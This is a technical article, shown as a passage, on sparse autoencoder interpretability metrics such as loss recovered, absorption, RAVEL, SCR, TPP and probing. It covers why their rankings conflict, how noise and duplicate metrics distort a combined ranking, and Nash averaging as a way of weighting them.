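# Combining Conflicting Interpretability Metrics into One Ranking

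## Sparse dictionaries, their scores and why the scores conflict

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. At each layer, a language model has an activation vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A single number in the list rarely means anything on its own, because the same unit, or position in the list, often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents far more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little.

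A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to separate those directions. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Researchers often call the whole SAE a dictionary too. Each direction belongs to a latent, a unit that is active on some inputs and zero on the rest. Ideally, one latent is active on French text and another on legal citations, so a person can see what the model is representing from the list of active latents.

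Nobody has a true list of the concepts inside a language model to check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against, so researchers rely on indirect scores, which often rank the same candidates differently. To pick one SAE, or to show that a new design improves on an old one, they need a way to combine these rankings into one. One option is to average the scores into a composite index. Another is to discard only the candidates that some rival matches or beats on every score, which may leave several. A third is to treat each score's ranking as a ballot and apply a voting rule. Economists, voting theorists and philosophers of science studied this problem long before SAEs existed, but how their results apply here depends on what the scores measure.

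### How an SAE works

Let $x$ be the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, the small open Google model behind most of the results below, it has 2,304 entries. The basic SAE computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

The encoder ($W_E$ and $b_E$) turns $x$ into $h$, which has one entry per latent. There are usually many more latents than entries in $x$, and the comparisons below use between 4,000 and 65,000. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of $h$ can be exactly zero. The decoder then builds a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by summing the active latents' directions, each scaled by its entry in $h$, and adding a fixed offset $b_D$. The direction of latent $j$ is column $j$ of $W_D$.

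Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1.$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. An SAE that uses more latents can reconstruct better, so the two terms conflict, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. One conflict between scores, reconstruction against sparsity, is therefore already in the loss.

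Later designs mostly change how sparsity is enforced. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of $h$ and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty term (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *SynthSAEBench*). BatchTopK makes this cut across a whole batch of tokens, so $k$ becomes the average number of active latents per token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Gated SAEs determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active, and p-annealing changes the form of the penalty during training.

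Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, are the odd ones out. The name comes from the nested Russian dolls. The designer picks a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, and the first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct $x$ alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. Leaving out any sparsity and auxiliary terms, the loss is

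$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents. A small group of latents can only do a decent job by itself if it covers common, general concepts, so those end up near the front.

### What the scores measure

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) combines eight evaluations and has become the standard benchmark for SAEs. The definitions here follow that paper unless another source is cited.

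L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Most researchers consider a lower L0 better because a person can make sense of 40 active latents more easily than 400. The benchmark uses L0 mainly as the axis for plotting its other scores.

Fidelity is how well the reconstruction stands in for the original activation. One can measure it directly by the squared error, but the benchmark's headline figure is loss recovered. The evaluator runs the language model three times on the same text and records its error at predicting the next token (the cross-entropy loss): once untouched ($H_{\text{orig}}$), once with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ ($H^*$), and once with zeros in place of $x$ ($H_0$). Then

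$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

A loss recovered of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0 means it predicts no better than with the activation replaced by zeros. If the loss is 2.0 with the original activation, 12.0 with zeros and 2.1 with the reconstruction, loss recovered is 0.99.

The explanation score, which the benchmark calls automated interpretability, measures whether a short description of a latent predicts when the latent is active. It adapts a method from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). A language model is given passages that activate the latent, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description. A judge, also a language model, then gets the description and 14 unmarked passages: two that activate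 the latent most strongly, two drawn with a preference for strong activation, and ten drawn at random. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent. The score is its accuracy averaged over 1,000 latents, and higher is better. If the ten random passages are all inactive, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 10 times out of 14, so the baseline is 0.71 rather than zero.

Explanation scores also come in several versions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), detection is the whole-passage task just described. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens are the right ones, and in simulation it guesses the activation strength from 0 to 10. The paper reports detection and fuzzing as the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random positive example outranks a random negative one), whereas the benchmark reports accuracy. A "detection score" can therefore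 be a different quantity in different papers.

The remaining scores, called downstream scores, come from using the latents to do a task. The simplest is k-sparse probing, which uses labelled examples of a concept such as "this text is in French". The evaluator averages each latent's activation over each text, keeps the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a logistic-regression classifier on those alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes/no tasks from five datasets and focus on $k=1$, where a high score means that a single latent tracks the concept. Applying the same method to the entries of the model's raw activations gives an accuracy of about 0.65.

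Absorption is a specific way for a latent to go wrong. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Whenever "short" appears both should be active, but the SAE can save one active latent by folding the S direction into the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off. The result is a latent that is active on words beginning with S, except for an arbitrary few. To measure this, the evaluator trains a classifier on the model's own activations to find the direction $p$ for each first letter, then finds the main latents for that letter by sparse probing. On tokens where the classifier is right but the main latents fall short of the full signal, the absorption score is

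$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its direction, and "abs" the set of other latents that make up the shortfall. If the "short" latent contributes 3 units of the S direction and the main latent 1, the score is 0.75. All other tokens score zero, and the evaluator averages over every token that the classifier gets right. Lower absorption is better, but Karvonen and colleagues publish one minus the average, so in their figures higher is better.

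RAVEL tests whether one can edit a single fact without changing related ones. For example, an evaluator might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The evaluator encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, trains a mask that picks which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and lets the model continue. The cause score is the rate at which the target attribute changes as intended, the isolation score is the rate at which the other attributes stay the same, and disentanglement is the average of the two. Higher scores are better. An intervention that Karvonen and colleagues trained specially for the task reached 0.87, which gives some idea of the highest score achievable in practice.

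Two related scores come from earlier work by several of the same researchers. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). For SCR, the evaluator trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so the classifier picks up gender along with profession. The evaluator then finds the latents that contribute most to a separate gender classifier, sets the top 20 or so to zero, and tests the biased classifier on a balanced set:

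$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the deletion, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. Higher scores are better, and a score of 0.4 means that deleting the latents closed 40% of the gap between $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$.

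TPP extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. The evaluator trains one classifier per class (accountant, architect, dentist and so on), deletes the latents that matter most for class $i$, and sees which classifiers suffer. Writing $A_j$ for the accuracy of classifier $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after that deletion,

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

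A good SAE damages the intended classifier and spares the others, so higher is better. (The formula in the benchmark paper has $A_{i,j} - A_j$ in both places, which would make a good SAE's score negative. The version above matches the verbal definition, and also the one that Chanin (2026) gives in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*)

Finally, the unlearning score measures how well dangerous knowledge can be removed from the model. The evaluator finds latents that are often active on hazardous biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia text, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. It then tests the model on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology (WMDP-bio) and unrelated subjects such as geography and US history (parts of MMLU). The evaluator tries several settings, discards any that lower accuracy on the unrelated subjects to 0.99 or below, and keeps the one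 with the lowest biology accuracy. The published score is reversed, so a higher score means more knowledge was removed.

### Where the scores disagree

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, p-annealing and Matryoshka. They used three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They trained all the SAEs on the same data in the same order. The L0 values range from 20 to 1,000, well beyond the 20 to 200 that researchers normally consider.

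Until then, most papers had compared architectures on the sparsity-fidelity curve, meaning loss recovered at a given L0. On that curve, at L0 below 100, BatchTopK came first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Although Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth there, they had the best results on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP between L0 40 and 200 on the largest dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. The advantage faded above L0 200, and on SCR it did not appear in Pythia-160M.

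ReLU SAEs scored worst of all the architectures on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but the widest of them, at L0 above 200, had the best 1-sparse probing scores in the suite. The metrics also conflict on p-annealing and Gated SAEs, with p-annealing ahead on absorption and Gated ahead on loss recovered.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four of these architectures with the same framework and reported every score in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, so their results show how the scores disagree. The table covers their dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. Each column shows the run with an L0 closest to 80.

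| Score | Better | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | lower | 80.8 | 83.0 | 79.6 | 107.2 |
| Loss recovered | higher | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.979 |
| Explanation score | higher | 0.831 | 0.813 | 0.820 | 0.844 |
| Probing, k = 1 | higher | 0.731 | 0.718 | 0.782 | 0.776 |
| 1 − absorption | higher | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.980 | 0.482 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | higher | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.607 | 0.573 |
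| SCR, 20 latents | higher | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.433 | 0.146 |
| TPP, 20 latents | higher | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.091 | 0.007 |
| Unlearning | higher | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.062 | 0.030 |

Matryoshka again leads on five downstream scores and trails BatchTopK on loss recovered, explanation score and unlearning. The ReLU SAE is last on six of the eight scores listed below L0 and first on the explanation score. Some of these gaps are tiny and may be noise, and Chanin thinks SCR and TPP should not be used at all. Dropping both would not remove the conflict, since Matryoshka would still lead on absorption, probing and RAVEL and trail on fidelity.

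Changing the sparsity of a single architecture produces the same kind of conflict. Ghosh and colleagues' six ReLU SAEs of this size and training budget range in L0 from 1,924 down to 107. With each reduction in L0, loss recovered falls (from 0.997 to 0.979 overall), one minus absorption worsens (from 0.788 to 0.482) and the explanation score rises (from 0.689 to 0.844). Probing accuracy peaks at 0.819 with an L0 of 378, which is the highest figure for any 500-million-token dictionary of this width on Gemma-2-2B.

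Karvonen and colleagues found much the same across their suite. The explanation score tends to be best at low L0, while loss recovered, RAVEL, TPP and absorption are best at high L0, and probing and SCR are often best at moderate values. The difference between SCR and TPP is surprising because both delete latents and measure the effect on classifiers, yet TPP scores best above an L0 of 400 and SCR does not. They suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise, but state that no single value is best for every task.

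Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally raised both loss recovered and the explanation score, but for most architectures it worsened absorption and SCR. Training data can also make the scores conflict. Ghosh and colleagues trained some SAEs on a subset of activations chosen for variety instead of a random subset. The varied subset gave higher explanation scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but lower loss recovered.

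The scores conflict partly because some of them reward opposite things. Absorption is the clearest case, because folding "starts with S" into "short" lowers L0 without hurting reconstruction, so training for sparsity produces it directly. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the effect of dictionary size to feature splitting, where a larger dictionary breaks one concept into many narrow ones. Narrow latents can be easy to describe and help reconstruction, but deleting 20 of them removes less of the concept. Matryoshka training counteracts splitting because the early latents have to stay general, but it reconstructs somewhat less accurately.

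Fidelity and latent quality can conflict even when the true concepts are known, at least in artificial data built to suit SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and checked how well each SAE recovered them. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, both in matching the true directions and in being active at the right times, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, improved reconstruction without learning the true directions. These results are a reason to trust fidelity less, but they don't show how to weigh it against another quality when an application needs both.

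New designs still show this conflict between scores. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a variant that matches or improves on its predecessors on several scores, particularly absorption and RAVEL, but its explanation score drops sharply at the lowest L0 values.

### The case against a single score

Karvonen and colleagues decline to name an overall winner. They write that the metrics "cannot be meaningfully combined into a single score" because users have different priorities, the metrics run on different scales, and some metrics are noisier than others. For example, one user may need readable latents while another needs accurate reconstruction, and the table shows TPP values below 0.1 but loss recovered values near 0.99. Any combination would need weights, and they think the choice of weights would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs.

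When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released the beta version of *SAEBench*, they already argued that the best SAE depends on the task and that one number would obscure this. The order can also change quickly on a single metric. In the beta, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs, but after the researchers improved the ReLU training procedure, ReLU SAEs had the most. The team believes the earlier result came from a large share of latents that were never active.

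The argument is strong against one official ranking for everybody, but weaker against a ranking for one user with one purpose, who may have good reasons for particular weights. It is also aimed at weighted averages. A method that uses only the order of the candidates on each metric is unaffected by the metrics' scales, but someone must still choose how much each metric counts, even if they weight them all equally. The benchmark's headline result, that Matryoshka SAEs do best on five of eight metrics, is a tally of this sort. Recommending an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable balance also involves weighing the metrics against each other. It seems hard to give useful advice about which SAE to choose without combining the metrics, even informally.

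### Four invented dictionaries

The example below uses four hypothetical dictionaries, A, B, C and D, with invented but realistic numbers, to make methods of combining metrics easier to compare. Disentanglement is the RAVEL score. The dictionaries may have different architectures, so B can reconstruct better at L0 60 than D does at L0 100.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (lower is better) | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
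| Loss recovered | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Explanation score | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Probing, k = 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Disentanglement | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Each row gives a ranking:

| Metric | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Sparsity (L0) | A, B, C, D |
| Loss recovered | B, C, D, A |
| Explanation score | A, B, C, D |
| Probing | A, B, D, C |
| Disentanglement | B, C, D, A |

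In social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, such a collection of rankings is called a profile. The metrics in this profile fall into two groups. Sparsity and the explanation score rank the dictionaries identically, and probing gives the same ranking except that D scores 0.01 higher than C. Loss recovered and disentanglement also give identical rankings, with A last. A researcher who wants to read through latents by hand has a reason to pick A, while one who wants to edit a single fact in the model has a reason to pick B.

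The rankings also don't show how far apart the candidates are. Loss recovered is 0.95 for A and 0.99 for B, a difference of only 0.04, but A leaves 5% of the loss unrecovered, five times B's 1%. A leads B by 0.02 on the explanation score. Whether that lead makes up for A's lower fidelity depends on how much weight a point of explanation score gets relative to a point of loss recovered, and the table doesn't give those weights.

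## Which scores are fit to be combined

A score can be a bad input to a ranking because it is noisy, tracks the wrong thing, or repeats another score under a different name. In the invented example, A beats B on three of the five metrics, but its lead on probing is only 0.01 and might disappear if the evaluation were run again. These problems don't show up in a plain average or a majority vote, so someone has to check for them before combining the scores.

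### Noise

Most SAEBench evaluations involve random choices, such as which latents to explain. To measure how much these choices matter, Chanin audited the benchmark by running each evaluation five times on the same SAE with a new random seed each time, so any spread in the results is measurement noise. The SAE was a JumpReLU dictionary with about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models.

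Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a score across the five runs. The difference between two single-run scores then has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin uses the 95% cut-off of a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

Two equally good SAEs should differ by more than this only about one time in twenty. Chanin calls it the minimum reliable difference.

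| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, benchmark default, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

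Some scores are much noisier than others. For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. For default probing, it is 0.035 at $k=1$ and 0.012 at $k=5$. It is as low as 0.004 for sae-probes, a newer variant that uses 113 datasets instead of five. These thresholds are rules of thumb, because the noise varied by up to a factor of two between the four SAEs that Chanin tested this way.

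Accounting for noise removes some of the conflicts in the scores that Ghosh and colleagues reported for their four dictionaries. BatchTopK led Matryoshka by 0.011 on the explanation score, which is within the noise. Matryoshka's leads over BatchTopK on probing (0.051) and disentanglement (0.023) are larger than the noise.

In the invented example, A's 0.01 lead over B on probing is well below the threshold of 0.035, so probing should be treated as a tie. A's 0.02 lead on the explanation score is just above its threshold of 0.016, so it still counts as a vote for A. If each metric gets one vote, A's 3 to 2 majority over B becomes a 2 to 2 tie, and the example no longer has a majority winner.

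These ties are not transitive. On probing, A (0.78) ties with B (0.77), and B ties with D (0.74), but A leads D by 0.04, which is above the threshold. So the dictionaries can't be sorted into groups of tied dictionaries, and a method that requires a consistent ranking from each metric will need an extra rule.

Calling the gap a tie also loses a little information. If the noise is roughly normal and there was no prior reason to favour either dictionary, a measured lead of 0.01 gives A about a three in four chance of really being ahead. Chanin's formula extends to averages over $S$ runs of each SAE, where the threshold becomes $t \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$. By that formula, resolving a gap of 0.01 takes about eight runs of each dictionary.

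Rerunning the evaluation isn't enough when the question is which *design* is better, because two SAEs of the same design can differ by chance in training. To separate the two effects, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, the number of nested sizes sampled at each training step. Each variant had three training seeds, and Chanin scored every run at nine points during training. The variance of each score then splits into three parts:

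$$\text{variant share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the variants' average scores, $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between training seeds of one variant, and $V_{\text{snapshot}}$ is the variance between points in one training run. In simulations with pure noise, the variant share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so Chanin used 0.20 as the threshold.

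Only seven of the 34 scores passed this test: mean squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, the fraction of latents that are ever active, sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$, and RAVEL disentanglement. For default probing at $k=1$, which failed, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%. For nine scores, the best variant differed with each of the three seeds. Chanin points out that a random score would do this 38% of the time, so the variance shares are better evidence, though the exact shares are also rough with only three seeds.

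Chanin measured how far the scores in the same data agree with each other, using the Spearman correlation, which is +1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Among four very different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at an L0 of 50 and 100), the mean correlation between scores was +0.44. Among the four Matryoshka variants it was +0.08, even after leaving out the scores that fluctuated more during training than they differed between SAEs. Default probing at $k=1$ and at $k=10$ had a correlation of −0.4, so the same test at two settings gave partly opposite rankings.

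Scores that measure different qualities should sometimes disagree, so low agreement isn't a fault in itself. But most of these scores also failed to separate the variants at all, so noise is the more likely explanation for the disagreement. When the candidates are variants of one design, much of the profile of rankings is probably due to chance, but a voting rule or an average will still produce a winner.

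### Weak connection to quality

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic model, where each SAE's true quality is known. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, and the set covered five architectures at seven levels of sparsity.

One measure of true quality is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each learned direction $w_i$ with a different true direction $d_{\pi(i)}$, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, and averages over the $n$ pairs:

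$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i \cdot d_{\pi(i)}|.$$

A second measure, an F1 score, measures how closely each latent comes to being active exactly when its true feature is. For most architectures, F1 falls as L0 rises, while MCC stays level or rises gently. So the two measures of quality can conflict even when the true features are known.

This table gives the Spearman correlation between MCC and three benchmark scores across the 35 SAEs. The columns go from the fewest latents used in the test to the most.

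| Score | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for one known feature (k = 1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents deleted) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents deleted) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing tracks true quality reasonably well, but TPP at its standard setting of 10 latents is unrelated to it. SCR with 500 deletions tends to rank better SAEs lower, so including it would make a combined ranking worse. At 10 deletions, SCR correlates decently with true quality, but even there a perfect SAE, built by hand from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

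Chanin's results on Gemma-2-2B make it less likely that the effect is an artefact of dictionary size. Deleting 500 latents removes an eighth of these small dictionaries but would remove under 1% of a dictionary with 65,000. The Gemma dictionaries had about 33,000 latents, and SCR and TPP with 500 deletions both got worse as training went on, which would make a barely trained SAE better than a finished one. Chanin rejects both scores because of these failures. The synthetic test can't check the explanation score, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

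A different check, by Chanin, does cover them. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent was active on the same tokens as before but wrote some other latent's direction. The shuffled SAE is useless for editing the model, and its RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290. But probing accuracy at $k=5$ hardly moved (0.858 to 0.857), and the explanation score stayed at 0.790. Both depend only on when latents are active, so they can't detect a broken decoder. Neither can L0, which is a count of active latents, so none of the three metrics that favor A over B in the invented example would reveal one.

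Partly random SAEs also get surprisingly high scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs alongside three handicapped versions. With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values. With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

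| | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On the explanation score, the soft-frozen version got 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90. (In this version of the test half the passages activate the latent, so guessing gives 0.5.)

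Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. I would make a weaker claim, because they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each score, and no baseline does best on all of them. In their significance tests, trained SAEs were ahead in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on disentanglement.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a learned component of length 0.6, which leaves a lot of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which cuts the learned component to about 0.3. Explained variance dropped to 0.691, but probing fell only to 0.637 and disentanglement to 0.681, so random directions seem to account for much of the probing and disentanglement scores.

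A metric that gives random directions a high score can still be fit for ranking, just as a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high still puts rooms in the right order. The synthetic results suggest that probing orders SAEs roughly correctly. But the high floor leaves only a narrow range of scores. On probing, the trained SAE scores 0.03 to 0.08 above the three baselines, and a single run can only resolve differences of at least 0.035. The high floor also makes the raw numbers misleading, because a probing score of 0.72 is only slightly better than a random decoder's. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting how well SAEs from different seeds match only alongside the value for a random dictionary. In some of its experiments, reconstruction looked converged while the match between decoders was within 1.5% of that random value.

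Reconstruction has the opposite problem to probing. It is precise but can be a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs of four architectures on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Discarding every noisy score would therefore leave mostly reconstruction scores, which could be high for an SAE that missed most of the features.

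Synthetic tests can also give conflicting rankings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka was best at recovering the true directions in their model. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four architectures on that model, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery, which might explain the disagreement, but these results can't settle which architecture is better.

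Whether a score is fit for use also depends on what the SAE is for. One popular use is steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text, to push the text towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better explanation scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six sparsity levels. A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

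Kendall's $\tau_b$ between the explanation and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. When there are no ties, $\tau_b$ is the share of SAE pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so the SAE with the better explanation score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and disappeared at L0 values of 520 and above. For Gated SAEs it was slightly negative, but not significantly so.

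Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that change the model's next-token predictions most when amplified, which raised steering scores considerably. The correlation between the explanation score and this improvement was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. They present this as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness, but the improvement is a percentage gain over each SAE's starting score, so an SAE that initially steered badly has more room to gain. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the explanation score predicts how well an SAE steers *after* the selection. The first result is the relevant one for ranking, and it suggests that the explanation score is a legitimate measure of readability but a weak proxy for steering performance.

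### Duplicates

The third fault only shows up when scores are combined. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that mean squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity rank SAEs almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97 in size. For the first two this follows from the definition:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the activations}}.$$

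The SAEs in a comparison normally reconstruct the same activations, so the denominator of explained variance is the same for each, and the SAE with the lowest error must have the highest explained variance. In Chanin's audit, the two scores ranked the four Matryoshka variants the same way with every seed.

Suppose someone adds mean squared error and explained variance to the invented example, and both rank the four dictionaries as loss recovered does: B, C, D, A. A still wins on sparsity, the explanation score and probing, but B now wins on loss recovered, mean squared error, explained variance and disentanglement. A's 3 to 2 majority becomes a 4 to 3 majority for B, although the added scores provide no new information about either dictionary. If probing counts as a tie because of noise, B wins 4 to 2.

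The effect is larger in a full benchmark. Chanin's 34 scores include SCR and TPP at seven settings each, ten versions of probing and one explanation score. If each score had one vote, SCR and TPP, the two least reliable tests, would have 14 of the 34 votes.

Scores that agree but measure different things are harder to handle. In the example, sparsity and the explanation score give the same ranking, and in real SAEs the explanation score tends to rise as L0 falls. Someone might still care about both, because a short list of active latents and a clear description of each one are separate benefits. Mean squared error and explained variance, by contrast, measure the same benefit. A correlation can't distinguish these two cases, so deciding which scores are duplicates requires some knowledge of what they measure.

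### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, designed a method that is supposed to handle duplicates automatically. They start with an example of three AI agents, here called X, Y and Z, and three tasks. Adding a fourth task that is nearly a copy of the third reverses the ranking:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of four |
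|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| Y | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| Z | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

Their solution, Nash averaging, sets the weights by means of an imaginary game. One player picks a candidate, or a random mix of candidates, and wants a high score. The opponent picks a metric, or a mix of metrics, and wants the score to be low. If $S$ is the table of scores, with a row for each candidate and a column for each metric, the players are solving

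$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\; p^{\top} S\, q,$$

where $p$ is the mix of candidates and $q$ the mix of metrics. At the equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their mix. The opponent's equilibrium mix $q^*$ supplies the weights, and each candidate's rating is its weighted average score, $Sq^*$. When there are several equilibria, the method takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly. If a metric appears twice, the opponent gains nothing from the copy, so the original's weight is split between the two and the ratings stay the same.

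The method needs all scores on one scale. In the table below, each metric in the invented example is scaled from 0 for the worst dictionary to 1 for the best, with L0 reversed. The bottom row gives the equilibrium weights.

| | Sparsity | Loss recovered | Explanation | Probing | Disentanglement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.75 |
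| C | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Weight | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 | |

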